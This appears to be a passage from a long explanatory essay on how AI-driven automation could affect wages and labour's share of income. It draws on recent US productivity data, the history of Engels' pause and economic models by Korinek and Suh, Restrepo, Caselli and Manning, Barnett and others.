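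An earlier release, from August, shows when the recent fall in the labour share happened. The share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the business sector it was about 3% below its 2017 level in both early 2024 and mid-2025, and more than 6% below by mid-2026. Over that last year, output per hour rose by 2.1% and the price of output by 4.7%, so hourly pay needed to grow by about 6.9% to keep the share steady. It grew by 3.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

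About half of the fall since 2017 therefore came in a year when pay did not keep up with prices. That can happen without any new technology, because firms can raise prices more often than they review pay. The statisticians have since revised the figures, so the exact proportions may change.

The change has been smaller in other countries. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, estimated in 2024 that labour's share of world income had fallen by 0.6 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and had then stayed flat. The same year, economists at the European Central Bank calculated that output per hour had grown by about 1% in the euro area since late 2019, compared with about 7% in the United States. European firms could buy the same AI tools, so access alone cannot explain the American lead, although American firms may have used the tools more.

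### How much of this is due to AI

More than 40% of American workers use AI at work, according to a household survey that SIEPR cites. If each of them saved 5% of their hours (two hours in a 40-hour week) and used all of that time to produce more, output per hour would be about 2% higher. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that would be about half a percentage point a year, or more than half of the rise in productivity growth since the previous business cycle. This estimate is rough, because the 5% is an assumption and people rarely turn all the time they save into extra output.

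The improvement has other possible causes. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, points out that employers have been getting more out of their existing staff while hiring little. This raises output per hour for a while, with or without AI, until the staff can do no more. Investment in AI also adds to output before anyone uses the AI to do a task. The servers and network equipment that American firms make for data centres count as output as soon as they are produced, and making them takes few hours of work per dollar of sales.

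The figures might also understate AI's contribution. SIEPR notes that a new technology can lower measured productivity at first, because firms divert people and money into reorganising. American firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the gains did not show up in the national statistics until the late 1990s.

AI may account for some of the recent growth in productivity, but the national figures can't show how much. The case that AI lowered labour's share of income is weaker, because most of the long decline happened before generative AI and much of the latest fall came from prices rising faster than pay.

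### Engels' pause

Output can grow for decades before pay follows. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels argued that industry had enriched its owners at the expense of its workers. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him in *Engels' Pause* (2009):

| Britain | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

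Allen's explanation is that the new technology needed far more capital, such as mills, machines and canals. Capital was scarce, so profits rose. Owners of capital did most of the saving, and their higher profits eventually paid for enough investment to equip the workforce. After that, wages grew at least as fast as output per worker. In the task model, wages also do better when firms can build more machines. Allen's account suggests that the wait for enough investment to raise wages can last longer than a working life.

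Historians dispute how large the pause was. Charles Feinstein, in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), estimated that working-class families' real earnings rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Gregory Clark's 2005 series, which uses building workers' pay and a different price index, shows faster growth. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue in *Unreal Wages?* (2019) that the usual estimates, which start from daily pay, assume too short a working year for the industrial period. If people worked more days, their yearly incomes grew more than daily rates imply, and some of the growth in output per worker would have come from the extra days rather than better machines.

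Nicholas Crafts raised a more basic objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022). He agreed that what workers could buy with their wages grew more slowly than output per worker, but found that labour's share of income had hardly changed. Both can be true if what workers buy, such as food and housing, rises in price relative to what the economy produces, such as cloth. Employers then pay workers the same share of revenue, but those wages buy less. On this reading, the period is a poor precedent for machines that shift income from workers to owners.

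Both explanations apply to recent American pay. Between 2017 and mid-2026, output per hour in the business sector rose by 20.2%, while hourly pay rose by 9.5% after adjusting for consumer prices, according to the August figures. Adjusted instead for the prices of what businesses sell, pay rose by 12.6%. The faster rise in consumer prices therefore accounts for about 30% of the gap between productivity and pay, and the fall in labour's share for the other 70%.

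## How wages behave as automation spreads to most tasks

In Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution, pay caught up with output only after owners had saved enough to equip the workforce with machines. Capital plays much the same role in models of future automation. Automation that saves money raises the average wage if firms can get as many machines as they want at a steady price, but it can lower the average wage if machines are scarce.

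### If machines never get more expensive

The earlier break-even condition for wages assumed a fixed stock of machines. If savers will instead finance any amount of investment at the going interest rate, the cost of renting a given machine stays the same. Caselli and Manning (2017) prove in *Robot Arithmetic* that any improvement in technology then raises wages, provided that workers are alike, markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, and production still needs people.

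The proof starts from what remains for workers after firms have paid for capital:

total pay = output − (interest rate + depreciation) × capital

Suppose a new technology lets the economy produce more with the labour and machines it already has. Firms respond by buying more machines until the last one only just covers its cost. The extra machines themselves therefore leave total pay unchanged, and workers receive the entire original gain in output.

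When sigma is 1, the size of the wage gain is easy to work out. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, shows that under these conditions the productivity gain equals the average change in wages multiplied by labour's share. Moving a small fraction of tasks, x, to machines raises productivity by x × ln(cost of labour / cost of machine), so

change in log wage per unit of tasks automated = ln(cost of labour / cost of machine) / labour share

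The formula for a fixed stock of machines also subtracts a displacement term. Here there is nothing to subtract, so the wage rises whenever the machine is cheaper at all. With a labour share of 60%, automating one percentage point of tasks has these effects on the wage:

| Labour costs this many times as much as the machine | Fixed stock of machines | Machines always available at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
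| 1.1 | −1.6% | +0.16% |
| 10 | +0.6% | +3.8% |

In the first row, wages fall by 1.6% without new investment. If firms add about 4.4% to the economy's machines, wages rise by 0.16% instead, but labour's share still falls from 60% to 59%.

The economist Herbert Simon published this result in 1965, before Caselli and Manning's paper, according to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). He noted an exception, that technology could lower wages if it needed so much more capital that interest rates rose sharply.

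With so-so automation, a small rise in the interest rate is enough to cancel the wage gain. Caselli and Manning show that when the interest rate rises, workers lose the increase multiplied by the capital stock. If that stock is worth three years of output, a rise of 0.03 percentage points would cancel the whole wage gain in the first row of the table, and a rise of nearly 0.8 points would cancel it in the second.

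Economists disagree about whether interest rates would rise. Caselli and Manning see no obvious reason they would, because in most models the rate depends on people's patience and the economy's growth rate, and technology does not change people's patience. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, argue that automation raises the returns to wealth, which can leave wages stagnant, and that the relevant returns have risen. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have stopped growing, but their reasoning also implies that rates would rise if AI made the economy grow much faster.

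### Ranking tasks by difficulty

Caselli and Manning compare the economy before a new technology with the economy after investment has adjusted to it, so their result does not cover the years in between. Korinek and Suh model those years, including a transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity, the computing power a machine needs to do them. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines can do every task up to a limit, I, which here rises over time.

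Machines and people are interchangeable in tasks below the limit. In the model, a unit of capital is the amount that does as much of such a task as one unit of labour. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, machines could do ten times as much of this work as the whole workforce.

Write Φ (phi) for the fraction of tasks that machines can do. If firms use machines for all of these tasks, each automated task gets K/Φ of capital and each human task gets L/(1 − Φ) of labour. Labour is scarce as long as the first amount is larger than the second, which means

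K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

With equal amounts of capital and labour, labour stops being scarce when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, this happens at 91% of tasks, and with a hundred times as much, at 99%. Past the threshold in each case, there are more workers than are needed for the tasks only people can do, so firms assign some of them to tasks that machines can also do. People then compete directly with machines, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital.

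### Why wages rise and then fall

While labour is scarce, the wage in Korinek and Suh's model works out as

wage = A × (q / n)^(1/σ)

Here A is the output that one unit of labour or capital would produce by itself, q is the average output of all tasks (total output divided by A) and n is the labour in each human task, L/(1 − Φ). The wage is high when each human task has little labour relative to the economy's output. Automation raises the wage if it increases output by a larger percentage than it increases n.

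Automation crowds workers into the remaining tasks, and the crowding gets worse as automation spreads. When machines can do 10% of tasks, automating one more percentage point adds about 1% to the labour in each human task. At 50% it adds 2%, and at 90% it adds 11%. The gain in output also shrinks, because the same machines are spread over more tasks and the advantage of having many machines per task disappears. The wage therefore rises at first and then falls. This agrees with Autor and Kausik's finding that the wage-maximising labour share depends on capital per worker.

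The fall can be sudden. One of Korinek and Suh's examples has ten times as much capital as labour and a sigma of only 0.2. With A and L set to 1, their formulas give:

| Tasks machines can do | Capital per automated task | Labour per human task | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
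| 82% | 12.2 | 5.6 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 11.5 | 7.7 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise through most of the spread of automation, because the tasks that still need humans hold back the whole economy and nearly all of the gains go to the people who do them. The wage starts to fall once machines can do roughly 83% of tasks. By 91%, it has lost about 85% of its peak value and is back at its level with no automation, although output is eleven times as large.

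The wage drops steeply because sigma is low. As the share of tasks automated rises from 82% to 87%, output (q) grows by 27% and labour per human task (n) by 38%, so q/n falls by about 8%. The wage depends on q/n raised to the power 1/sigma, which is 5 when sigma is 0.2, so the wage falls by 35%.

The effects are milder when there is less capital and tasks replace each other more easily. If capital equals labour and sigma is 0.5, the wage peaks at about 1.5 when machines can do 29% of tasks, then falls by around 30%. In that case, full automation only doubles output.

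The example suggests that rising wages are poor evidence of how further automation will affect wages. In this economy, wages rise nearly all the time while machines take over the first four fifths of tasks.

### The race between automation and investment

These examples hold the stock of capital fixed. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital makes labour scarcer again. When machines can do 90% of tasks, labour stays scarce if the economy has more than 9 units of capital for each unit of labour. The threshold rises to 19 units at 95% and 99 units at 99%. Each time the share of human-only tasks halves, the stock of capital has to roughly double to keep labour scarce.

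Korinek and Suh work out who wins this race if there is always an endless supply of harder tasks and machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining ones each year. With the values they use for their simulations, including a sigma of 0.5, long-run wage growth is:

| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
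| 15% | 6% |
| 18% or more | None |

When automation proceeds at up to 9% a year, faster automation is better for wages, because capital is plentiful and each newly automated task gives firms another use for it. Between 9% and 18%, the pace of investment limits wages. Above 18%, automation permanently outpaces investment and the wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

The growth rates are illustrations rather than forecasts. They assume that in a highly automated economy a machine produces half its own value every year, which lets capital grow by 18% a year. But the pattern holds for other values, and it shows that wages can fall even if some tasks are never automated.

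In the middle range, wages rise, but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh give the limit of this share as one, which appears to be a slip.

### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. All of them start with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income.

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | What happens to wages |
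|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | An endless supply; machines take over 1% of what remains each year | Grow by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Most disappear quickly, but an endless supply of harder ones remains | Collapse, then start to grow again around year 9 |

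With these starting values, the wage is initially about 2.8 times the level it collapses to, so a collapse would cut today's pay by nearly two thirds. Output, however, eventually grows by 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has an extreme scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Growth of 18% a year would raise GDP by that much in under two years.

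The cost of capital also changes greatly in the simulations. The starting values imply that capital earns about 6% a year after depreciation, but after the collapse it earns 40%. This does not contradict Caselli and Manning, whose result does not cover rising interest rates or machines that can replace people completely.

In the fourth scenario, wages collapse because automation arrives faster than firms can build machines. They recover because firms keep building and some tasks remain that only people can do. Without those tasks, extra machines would not make labour scarce again. The recovery may do little to make up for what workers lose if their pay collapses for several years.

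Slower automation could avoid a collapse in wages. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that maximises wage growth and apply it to the baseline AGI scenario. A government following this rule would not need to slow automation for the first 14 years. After that, it would reserve some tasks for people, and wages would keep growing. The lost output would be small at first, but would eventually reach almost everything the economy could have produced.

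### How many hard tasks there are

The scenarios differ in how many hard tasks exist and how quickly machines reach them. If each doubling of computing power lets machines do 5% of the tasks that remain, and computing power doubles every year, machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks each year. If it doubles twice a year, they take over nearly 10%. The same improvement in computers harms wages in an economy with few hard tasks but not in one with many.

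Korinek and Suh assume these distributions rather than measure them. Task complexity may have a limit, since a human brain can only do a finite amount of computing and a finite amount of computing power would therefore be enough for anything a person can do. But there may be no limit if people keep some tasks for themselves by law or custom, whatever machines can do. The fourth scenario relies on reasons of this kind to justify its endless supply of human tasks.

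The history of automation cannot show whether the supply of hard tasks is endless or large but limited, because the two look the same until machines get close to the limit. How difficult a task is for people is also a poor guide to how complex it is for machines. For example, computers could multiply large numbers long before they could recognise a cat.

### Workers with different skills

The results so far assume that all workers are alike. Caselli and Manning find that when workers differ, the average real wage still rises if investment goods, such as machinery, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. At least one group of workers must gain, but others, even a majority, can lose. If workers can move freely between occupations, everyone gains, because pay differences between occupations stay the same.

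Restrepo's equation allows average pay to rise while some workers' pay falls. Suppose workers receive 60 of an economy's output of 100, with 20 going to clerks and 40 to everyone else. Firms automate one percentage point of tasks, labour costs 1.1 times as much as the machines, and the cost of capital is constant. Total pay rises by about 0.1. If the clerks' pay falls by 1%, or 0.2, everyone else gains about 0.3, or 0.7%. Average pay rises by 0.16%, as before, even though the clerks, who received a third of all pay, now earn less.

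Restrepo shows that a group of workers loses from automation only if its members find it hard to move to other tasks and the savings from automation are small. He reports an estimate that automation has raised the general level of American wages by 6% since 1980.

Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can do. Once machines can do every task a worker can do, that worker earns only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work.

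At the start of the simulations, 39% of tasks are not yet automated. If a fifth of the workforce could do none of them, and the capital stock were the same, those workers would earn about 8% of the wage everyone would earn if all workers could do these tasks. The others would earn 18% more than that common wage, because fewer people would compete for human tasks, and output would be 13% lower. In the long run, a shrinking minority could earn more and more while most people earn no more than a machine. People with valuable skills lose most once machines can do their work, because their wages were higher to begin with.

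This version ranks all workers on a single scale, which is a strong simplification. A translator who loses work to AI may be unable to do a lawyer's remaining tasks but able to do a nurse's after some training. If many people can switch like this, the losses spread more evenly and the outcome is closer to that of the model in which workers are alike.

### When the right machines do not exist yet

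The model with interchangeable capital assumes that firms can move existing machines to any newly automated task. In practice, many machines suit only certain tasks; a tractor, for example, cannot be used to answer emails. Korinek and Suh therefore consider the case where AI suddenly becomes able to do a group of tasks but firms do not yet have the compute (computing power to run it) for them.

When tasks first become automatable, people go on doing them and wages do not change. As firms install compute, it gradually replaces people in these tasks. The displaced workers move into other tasks, which lowers wages, while traditional capital earns more. Once compute does all of the newly automated tasks, wages start to rise, because more compute makes those tasks cheaper and so raises demand for the tasks people still do. The high return on compute then falls until it equals the return on other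 capital.

Investment therefore lowers wages before it raises them, the opposite of its effect in the rest of the model. A shortage of chips protects workers for a while, so steady pay during a shortage is weak evidence of how pay will change when the shortage ends.

### Does more capital always help?

In Korinek and Suh's model, the limit of automation rises at a pace that does not depend on how much people save. If investment itself speeds up automation, saving more may not protect wages. Acemoglu (2025) shows in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages* that more capital always raises wages in a competitive economy if technology stays the same, because each worker has more to work with. But plentiful capital also makes it more profitable to invent and adopt automation, and this response can be strong enough to lower wages.

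In Acemoglu's long-run model, technology makes workers more productive as well as automating tasks, so wages always grow in the long run. This fits most of the twentieth century, when wages rose while capital grew quickly. A higher saving rate still leads to more automation, which lowers wages at first and can slow their growth afterwards. Falling wages then reduce the incentive to automate, as in the race between automation and new tasks.

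The models also differ on who will pay for the machines. Workers' savings finance some investment, and automation can reduce the income they save from. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can pay for itself. In their model, income goes to workers, owners of ordinary capital and owners of "artificial labour", meaning AI systems that do human work but can be built and owned like machines. Each group saves a fixed share of its income.

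Edhan and Hellman use "breakaway" to mean the point at which owners' savings alone can fund further automation. Before then, automation also needs some of the workers' savings, so automation that cuts pay quickly can reduce the savings that fund it. Suppose continued automation needs investment of 25 a year, workers receive 60 and save 10% of it, and owners receive 40 and save half. Owners provide 20 and workers 6, just enough together. If automation shifts income to 45 for workers and 55 for owners, the owners alone provide 27.5. Edhan and Hellman find that such a shift in income can be enough for breakaway even if output falls slightly.

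Breakaway does not determine whether pay rises or falls. Adding artificial labour always increases the owners' savings, but it lowers workers' total income if AI replaces people easily enough and raises it otherwise. Close to full automation, total pay can fall because fewer jobs need a person, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

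## What labour would be worth if machines could do every task

Even if machines become better than people at every task, others can still gain by hiring people, but the wage on offer may be very low. The gain comes from comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would, and even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. Some economists go further and argue from comparative advantage that people will keep well-paid work.

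### What comparative advantage proves

Suppose people and machines can both produce engineering designs and medical consultations:

| Output per hour | Designs | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 2 |
| Machine | 10 | 5 |

The machine makes designs ten times as fast as a person but gives consultations only 2.5 times as fast. It could make two designs in the time it takes to give one consultation, whereas a person could make only half a design in the time they take to give one. If machines do some of both, a consultation sells for as much as two designs. By giving consultations for an hour, a person can then earn the value of four designs, but they could make only one design in that time.

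The argument rests on four assumptions:

- Machine time is limited, so an hour spent on one task is an hour lost to another.
- The machine's lead over people is larger in some tasks than in others.
- Hiring a person costs nothing except the wage.
- People can work without using anything that machines also need, such as land or energy.

If these hold, people will always have some work that others will pay for, however good the machines get. But an hour of the person's consultations saves 0.4 hours of machine time, so nobody will pay more for that hour than the machine time costs.

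Some people can also lose a great deal. Before the machines arrived, a design sold for two consultations, because people could switch between the two kinds of work. Afterwards it sells for half a consultation. Someone who can only make designs still has work and gains by trading, but an hour of that work buys a quarter as many consultations as before. If designs were traded for meals instead of consultations, that person might not earn enough to live on.

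Even the guarantee of some work fails if employing people takes up too much machine time. Suppose an hour of human work saves 0.4 hours of machine time but requires 0.3 hours of it for instructions and checking. The net saving is only 0.1 hours, so the ceiling on pay falls by three quarters. If instructions and checking take 0.4 hours or more, nobody hires the person. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, published on Am I Stronger Yet?, that the theory's simplifying assumptions break down in this way. A reader replied on Second Thoughts, Newman's blog, that customers would accept lower-quality human work because AI would cost so much more. That answers the objection about quality, provided that demand for AI elsewhere keeps its price high.

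In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm may keep a task for people because a machine would lower the quality of the whole product. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that once machines are faster and more reliable, a firm may refuse to use a person for the same reason.

In the *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) model, a worker with exactly an AI's abilities is worth the cost of one machine. A worker who is better than AI at coordinating others can earn more, even if AI is far better at everything else. But in a simulation where AI keeps improving at the work itself, pay falls for coordinators and other workers alike, and only the coordinators stay employed.

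### The optimistic case

Smith (2024), in the Noahpinion blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that most people could have good jobs even if AI were better at everything. In his example, a given amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. It makes sense to use the compute for engineering and have the human doctor see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value seeing the patient.

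The example works only if there is enough engineering to do. If compute becomes so plentiful that more engineering is worth less than $1,000, AI will also see patients, and the human doctor will earn a fifth of whatever that compute can earn. Smith replies that compute will stay valuable because more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more uses for AI.

Trammell told Patel that chip progress, usually described as computing power doubling every 18 months, also means that the value of a given amount of computation has halved every 18 months. But Patel pointed out that the H100, one of Nvidia's main AI chips, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, because better models had made time on it more valuable.

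When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called this outcome possible, not certain. It requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of compute.

### Work valued by the compute it saves

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work if it has enough compute, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. The first assumption covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and social tasks, where he argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

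Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Unless the economy does more and more of it, either growth stops or the price of the work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The other kind is supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts, design and customer support. The economy can grow without doing more of it.

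In the model, AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose only people maintained power lines. The number of people is fixed, so as compute grew, maintenance would become scarcer compared with everything else. Its price would rise until it became profitable to move some compute into it. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, because the theory allows a large producer to make everything while a small one specialises.

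Once compute does some of every essential task, an hour of human work is worth only the compute it saves. In the two-product example, an hour of consultations saves 0.4 machine-hours and an hour of designs saves 0.1, so the person gives consultations. If both kinds of work are bottlenecks, total output is

output = A × (Q + h × H)

Here Q is the hours of machine time, H is the hours of human work, h is the machine time that an hour of human work saves (0.4), and A is the output from one more hour of machine time. The wage is A × h. Before full automation, more compute can raise wages, because firms need people and compute together. In this formula the two simply add up, so more compute leaves the wage where it was. With A at 100 and 1,000 hours of human work, the results are:

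| Machine-hours | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140,000 | 40 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 1,040,000 | 40 | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | 10,040,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

The labour share falls towards zero because output keeps growing while total pay does not. Better algorithms do not necessarily lower the wage. If machines become twice as fast at everything, an hour of human work saves half as much machine time, but each hour of machine time produces twice as much, so the wage stays at 40. The wage falls if machines become faster only at the work that people do best.

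People keep supplementary work only while they cost less than the compute that could replace them. AI may never take over a hotel receptionist's job, but hotels would automate it if receptionists' pay rose above the cost of that compute. Restrepo's model therefore conflicts with Smith's suggestion that in a society with an income of $10 million per person, people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. However rich patients are, they have no reason to pay a human doctor more than an equally good AI appointment would cost.

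The labour share might take a long time to collapse. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10^21. On those figures, computers now have the computing power of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match 8 billion people, computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold to 8 million-fold, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. This estimate is very rough, because AI may need much more or much less computation than a brain to do the same job.

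### Gradual and abrupt transitions

How wages get to that point depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do a task but compute is scarce, firms automate it only when the wage has risen to the cost of the compute that would replace the worker. Pay therefore changes smoothly. It can fall for a time in occupations being automated, but total pay rises throughout.

If compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Suppose a translator earns 60 an hour because AI cannot yet handle one kind of document, and the compute to do an hour of the translator's work would cost 5. Once AI can handle those documents, the translator has no other task to move to, and pay drops from 60 to 5 at once. People whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn unusually high pay, but only until AI can do them. Total pay can jump up or down as firms automate more tasks.

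In their *Discussion* (2025) of the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian expect some tasks to wait for compute and others for better AI. They also question the assumption that compute will keep growing. The quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. More specialised chips, including those used for AI, kept improving for longer. Better algorithms can also make up for slower chips. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023 algorithmic progress did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. If both kinds of progress slow down, replacing people could remain too expensive for a long time, and the economy might never build enough compute to reach Restrepo's end point.

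### Could workers do without AI?

Wages stop growing in Restrepo's model, but he argues that total pay cannot fall below what it would have been without AI, because workers could always set up a separate economy and produce as they did before. Suppose 1% of the workforce could produce goods worth 1 billion on their own but earned only 0.8 billion in the AI economy. Their work there would add only as much as they earned, so moving them out would raise total output by 0.2 billion. In a competitive market somebody would already have taken that opportunity, so they must earn at least 1 billion in the AI economy.

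The argument is about total pay, so one occupation can still lose while another gains. It also starts from an economy with no AI or computers. Thompson and colleagues point out that it therefore does not show workers would gain by moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one. In Korinek and Suh's example of a sudden collapse, the wage never drops below its pre-automation level, so Restrepo's condition holds throughout, yet workers lose most of their peak pay.

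The argument fails if workers in the separate economy need something that AI also needs and nobody can make more of. Suppose a farmer grows 10 tonnes of grain on a rented field, pays 2 tonnes in rent and keeps 8. If an AI company offers the landowner the equivalent of 12 tonnes to put solar panels on the field, the farmer cannot match the offer. Benzell and Fradkin make the same objection in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, where people go to the forest for wood to make tools and find that AI has taken it. Benzell still gave a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are now.

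Restrepo accepts the objection but expects it to matter less in practice, because AI should also help increase the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that the combined income from labour and fixed resources would still rise. In the example, a farmer who owned the field would be better off, because they could rent it out for 12 tonnes. The outcome therefore depends partly on who owns the land.

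### Wages below subsistence

The most pessimistic case is Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Epoch AI, January 2025). Barnett argues that if AI systems can replace people in every task, building more of them is like adding workers to the economy. The effect on wages then depends on whether everything else workers need can grow as fast. Railways, factories and roads take a long time to build, so wages could fall sharply in the short run. In the long run, land and energy limit how much these other inputs can grow.

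We can work out the size of the long-run effect in the Cobb-Douglas formula that Barnett uses, where each input keeps a constant share of income. Suppose the number of workers, human and artificial, and the amount of equipment grow by the same factor while fixed resources don't grow at all. The wage then changes as follows:

| Share of income going to fixed resources | Workers and equipment grow 100-fold | Workers and equipment grow a million-fold |
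|---|---|---|
| 5% | −21% | −50% |
| 20% | −60% | −94% |

Better technology can offset these falls in wages, but it would have to make the economy 26% more productive in the mildest case and about 16 times more productive in the harshest. Barnett thinks it could keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because there are physical limits to what technology can do. Even growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

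Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because the population fell when people could not feed themselves, which made the survivors' labour scarcer. If AI can replace people, the lowest possible wage becomes the cost of running an AI system that does the same work, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence by 2045 and a two in three chance by 2125. These personal judgements already allow for laws that protect human jobs and for customers who prefer human workers.

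Smith accepts that people and AI compete for energy and thinks this could make his optimistic case fail, and he favours legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can use. But he expects other limits to constrain compute first, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. This comparison is weak support, since each new factory also produces far more computing power than the last.

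Trammell thinks fixed resources hardly affect wages today because their owners receive only a small share of income. The table supports this, since halving the wage takes a million-fold expansion when the share is 5%. However, the share could rise as these resources become scarcer, if firms cannot easily use something else instead.

People whose wages fall below subsistence can still live on other income, such as returns on investments. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse while most people live much better because of such income. Whether most people live better depends on who owns the machines and how governments share the proceeds. Comparative advantage does not determine either.

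### When full automation raises wages

Trammell's analysis covers more cases than Barnett's. He asks what happens to wages when AI and robots can produce everything on their own more cheaply than people can. The answer depends on whether people are still of some extra use alongside machines, and on what happens to output when people and machines both double:

| If people and machines both double, output | People still add something different | Machines replace people perfectly |
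|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Unclear | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Unclear |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The middle row is the usual assumption in economics. With perfect replacement, the wage settles at a fixed level that theory alone cannot determine. Trammell rejects Korinek and Suh's calculation that this level would be low, because other equally reasonable ways of extending today's economy to full automation give completely different answers. If people still add something different, the wage keeps rising as machines multiply, even though labour's share of income shrinks. Edhan and Hellman similarly conclude that labour income can survive as the tasks that need a person disappear, provided that technology makes people more productive fast enough or capital grows enough.

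Trammell also points out that, contrary to a common intuition, people could still earn decent wages even if robots could do every job using only a little electricity. Cheap robots in one occupation do lower pay there. But if robots can do every job, that electricity can produce a lot of valuable goods, so its price rises, which makes robots more expensive to run.

Wages can fall even if doubling both people and machines doubles output. Suppose capital can either equip people or produce goods by itself. If production without people becomes more profitable, investors move their money there, leaving people with fewer tools. In Trammell's example, if half of the income from production with people goes to the owners of equipment, each doubling in the productivity of machine-only production halves the wage. The wage falls towards zero unless the tools that help people also improve. A separate economy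 would not solve this, because its members would have to pay as much for their equipment as it could earn in machine-only production.

Caselli and Manning's more hopeful result assumes that firms can rent capital at a steady price, which does not hold in this exception. The exception may arise without full automation, since capital could already be moving from equipment for people to data centres, though data centres also run tools that people use.

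### How much human-made work people would have to want

The argument so far assumes that customers care only about the result, not about who produces it. If they want a person to do the work, compute cannot cap that person's wage. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where people pay to watch human effort. They add that the economy could still grow without limit if AI did everything else, so this demand would not prevent most of Restrepo's results.

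If output grew enough, spending a small share of it on human work would keep total pay at its present level. American workers now receive about 53% of output. If output grew tenfold, total pay would stay the same if 5.3% of all spending went to people for their work, and if it grew a hundredfold, about 0.5% would be enough. If half the price of a human service went on premises, equipment and profit, customers would have to spend twice as much on such services to keep pay the same. Keeping labour's share at 53% would take more than half of all spending, however large the economy became.

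Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects demand for human work to be substantial. He defines a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and the arts. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on these. In 2022, American households in the top fifth by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, though many of these jobs may exist because machines cannot yet do them rather than because customers insist on a person.

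Trammell doubts that comparisons between rich and poor show what will happen as everyone gets richer. The rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, and people are now hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, yet performers still receive a tiny share of total spending. He argues that this is because new technology keeps creating new things to buy. He expects AI to create them faster, and few of them to need a human maker. Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because the sector he means includes jobs such as a doctor's, where AI might do everything except talk to the patient. Imas does not claim that labour will keep its present share of income.

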